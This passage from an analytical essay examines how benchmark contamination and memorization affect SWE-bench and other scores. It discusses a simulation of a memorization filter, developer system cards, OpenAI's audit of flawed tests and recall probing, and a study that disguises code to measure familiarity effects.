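A simulation in kmdupr33's GitHub repository *anthropic-error* shows a more basic problem. It uses 500 made-up problems, each with a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9. An older model solves about 80% of them. A newer model solves the same problems and about half of the rest, and its memorization score on each newly solved problem is 0.1 to 0.65 higher, capped at 0.9. In the simulation, the whole improvement therefore comes from problems with raised memorization scores. The table shows the average results of applying Anthropic's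 filter to this data.

| Cut-off | Problems kept | Older model | Newer model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no filter) | 100% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 72% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 88.1% | 89.0% | 0.9 |

The newer model stays ahead at every cut-off above 0.15 even if memorization accounts for its entire improvement, so its lead is not enough to rule out memorization. The pattern also resembles Anthropic's results, because the newer model's score hardly changes as the filter relaxes, while the older model's falls.

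The size of the lead is more informative. In the simulation, dropping 16% of the problems cuts the lead by almost half. Anthropic dropped up to 15%, and the lead shrank by at most 37% on Multilingual, 27% on Verified and 14% on Pro. These results fit a mixture of real improvement and some memorization better than they fit the simulation.

However, that comparison assumes that the auditor gives higher scores to memorized solutions. If it could not detect them, the simulated lead would stay at about 10 points at every cut-off. A result that holds across cut-offs therefore shows that the conclusion does not depend on the developer's choice of cut-off, but the auditor may still be unable to detect memorized solutions.

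Anthropic could test the auditor by training a copy of the model on the reference patches for some problems, then counting how many of those problems the auditor flags. This would be like testing an n-gram search by planting known copies in training data.

### Anthropic's reports in June and July 2026

Two later system cards contain less about memorization in SWE-bench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, reports that Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, and refers readers to the April card for the memorization screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports scores of 96.0% and 79.2%, and its SWE-bench section does not mention a screen. Neither card's SWE-bench section addresses the objections.

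A screen of one model is poor evidence about its successors, because they may have trained on newer data or memorized more of the same data. Anthropic should rerun the screen for each model whose SWE-bench score it reports.

The July card includes tests less likely to have leaked. One is DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks written from scratch, on which Opus 5 scored 68.8%. For research mathematics, Anthropic used problems released in June 2026, after the model's knowledge cut-off in May. With new tasks, evaluators don't have to judge whether an answer came from memory, but the tasks become less useful as later models train on them.

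### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining problems had faulty tests, and the leading models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training.

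To examine the tests, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests require details that the issue never mentions. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix fails if the agent chooses another name. Other tests check for fixes to separate bugs that the issue does not describe.

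These flaws can help reveal memorization, because a model that supplies an unmentioned name may have seen it before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed the `edit_only` parameter in Django, a widely used web framework. The issue did not explicitly ask for it, but GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and placed it in about the right version.

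The same audit casts doubt on the latest scores. About 82 of the problems are flawed, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. To score 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have solved at least 51 of the 82 in an average run, and Opus 5 must have solved at least 62 to score 96.0%. Memorization could explain this, but the models may also be good at guessing a project's naming habits, and some of the flawed problems may be easier than the engineers thought.

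OpenAI then tested directly whether three models had memorized the problems. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. GPT-5 could see the issue, reference patch and tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the problem the answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts.

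OpenAI published one example for each model, and they are not equally convincing:

| Model | What the prompt gave away | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The problem's ID and most of the issue's title, about avoiding a database query when a username is missing | The exact patch, including a check for a missing password |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The ID and a description of the behaviour that the repair stops | The file, the method, a comment word for word and the code that the repair changed |
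| Gemini 3 Flash | The ID alone | Details of the issue and the patch, with correct line numbers |

The Gemini example is the strongest. The patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns so that usernames cannot end with a line break. Many Python programmers would make the same change, so a match during a normal test would be weak evidence of a leak. But the prompt contained nothing about usernames, so the model must have connected the ID to the username problem.

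The GPT-5.2 example is good evidence too, although a model that knows Django well might have guessed the password check. The Claude example is weaker. The reference patch deletes the comment and code that Opus 4.5 quoted, so both were in the project before the repair, and any agent working on the problem could read them. The prompt also revealed what the repair was meant to do. The answer shows that the model had memorized part of the project's code, but doesn't clearly show that it had memorized the solution.

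These examples show that some problems leaked, but OpenAI does not say how many problems each model could recall or how much this raised its score. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a temporary replacement. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

### Revealing an issue piece by piece

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much models can recall of SWE-bench Verified. Human experts divided each issue into pieces and arranged them from general to specific. The model started with only the problem's ID and a few pieces, without access to the project's code, the reference patch or the tests. After each round, the experts compared its answer with the hidden material to look for correct details that the prompt had not yet supplied. They then revealed more of the issue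 or asked for more concrete evidence.

The experts sorted the results into four levels: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or names, recall of how the fix works, and recall of the patch or tests. For every model, more than 65% of the problems showed clear evidence of a leak, and more than 18% reached the highest level. On 500 problems, that is more than 325 with clear evidence and more than 90 at the highest level.

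The 18% figure is more convincing than the 65% figure. A model that knows a project well can often guess which file handles a feature, especially after reading part of the issue, and the guess would look like recall. Running the same procedure on issues written after the model's training would show how often this happens. If the experts reported recall of file names in 40% of those issues, for instance, much of the 65% would come from ordinary knowledge of the project.

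Chen and colleagues then tested whether familiarity affects scores. They disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it, without changing the program's behaviour or the bug.

| Model | Original problems | Disguised problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
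| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (the 300 problems with the strongest signs of a leak) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Alone, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points and left the other two unchanged. A check that looks only for copies of the issue would therefore miss much of the advantage that models get from familiar code.

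The drop could also mean that the disguised code is harder to read. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues from after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their view that the disguise does not make problems harder to solve, but the sample is small. On the older problems, the disguise cut the model's score by about a quarter. The same relative drop on the newer issues would be only about five problems, which chance could easily hide.

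Even if familiarity explains the whole drop, not all of it is contamination. Learning Django's structure from public code would also help a model fix new Django bugs. The disguise removes this advantage along with any help from leaked solutions, so the drop overstates how much the benchmark itself leaked.

### How these checks compare with n-gram counts

Each method has its own false alarms and blind spots.

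| Check | Sign of a leak | Other explanation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram count | The training data contains text from the test | Standard wording | Paraphrases and translations |
| Comparison with the reference patch | The agent's patch repeats the reference | There is only one sensible fix | A remembered idea in newly written code |
| Questions about the problem | The model gives details that the prompt lacks | A good guess | Memories that the questions do not bring out |
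| Changed version of the problem | The score falls | The new version is harder | Memory that still helps with the new version |

An n-gram count gives the same result every time for fixed data and settings. The result of an output check depends on the prompts, the number of attempts and often a judge model, so a report needs to state all of these as well as the cut-off. An output check is useful even to developers who have the data, because it can show whether a model retained text it was trained on. An overlap count cannot show this unless the developer also compares scores, as is done to estimate performance gain.

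Anthropic used both approaches in April for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It searched the pre-training data for distinctive answers and confirmed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were there. The benchmark would have looked heavily contaminated by an overlap count. Anthropic then changed 100 questions or images by hand so that the answers differed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the changed questions than on the originals.

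Anthropic reasonably concluded that memorization had little effect on the CharXiv score. But all three models scored higher on the changed questions, so those questions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small benefit from memorization. Sampling noise could hide one too, since the standard error is about 3.5 points with 100 questions and a score near 86%.

The approach works only if someone can write new questions of similar difficulty. Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on university exams and textbooks, in its training data. It could create suitable variants for only a small, unrepresentative part of the test, and it left the MMMU-Pro score out of the card.
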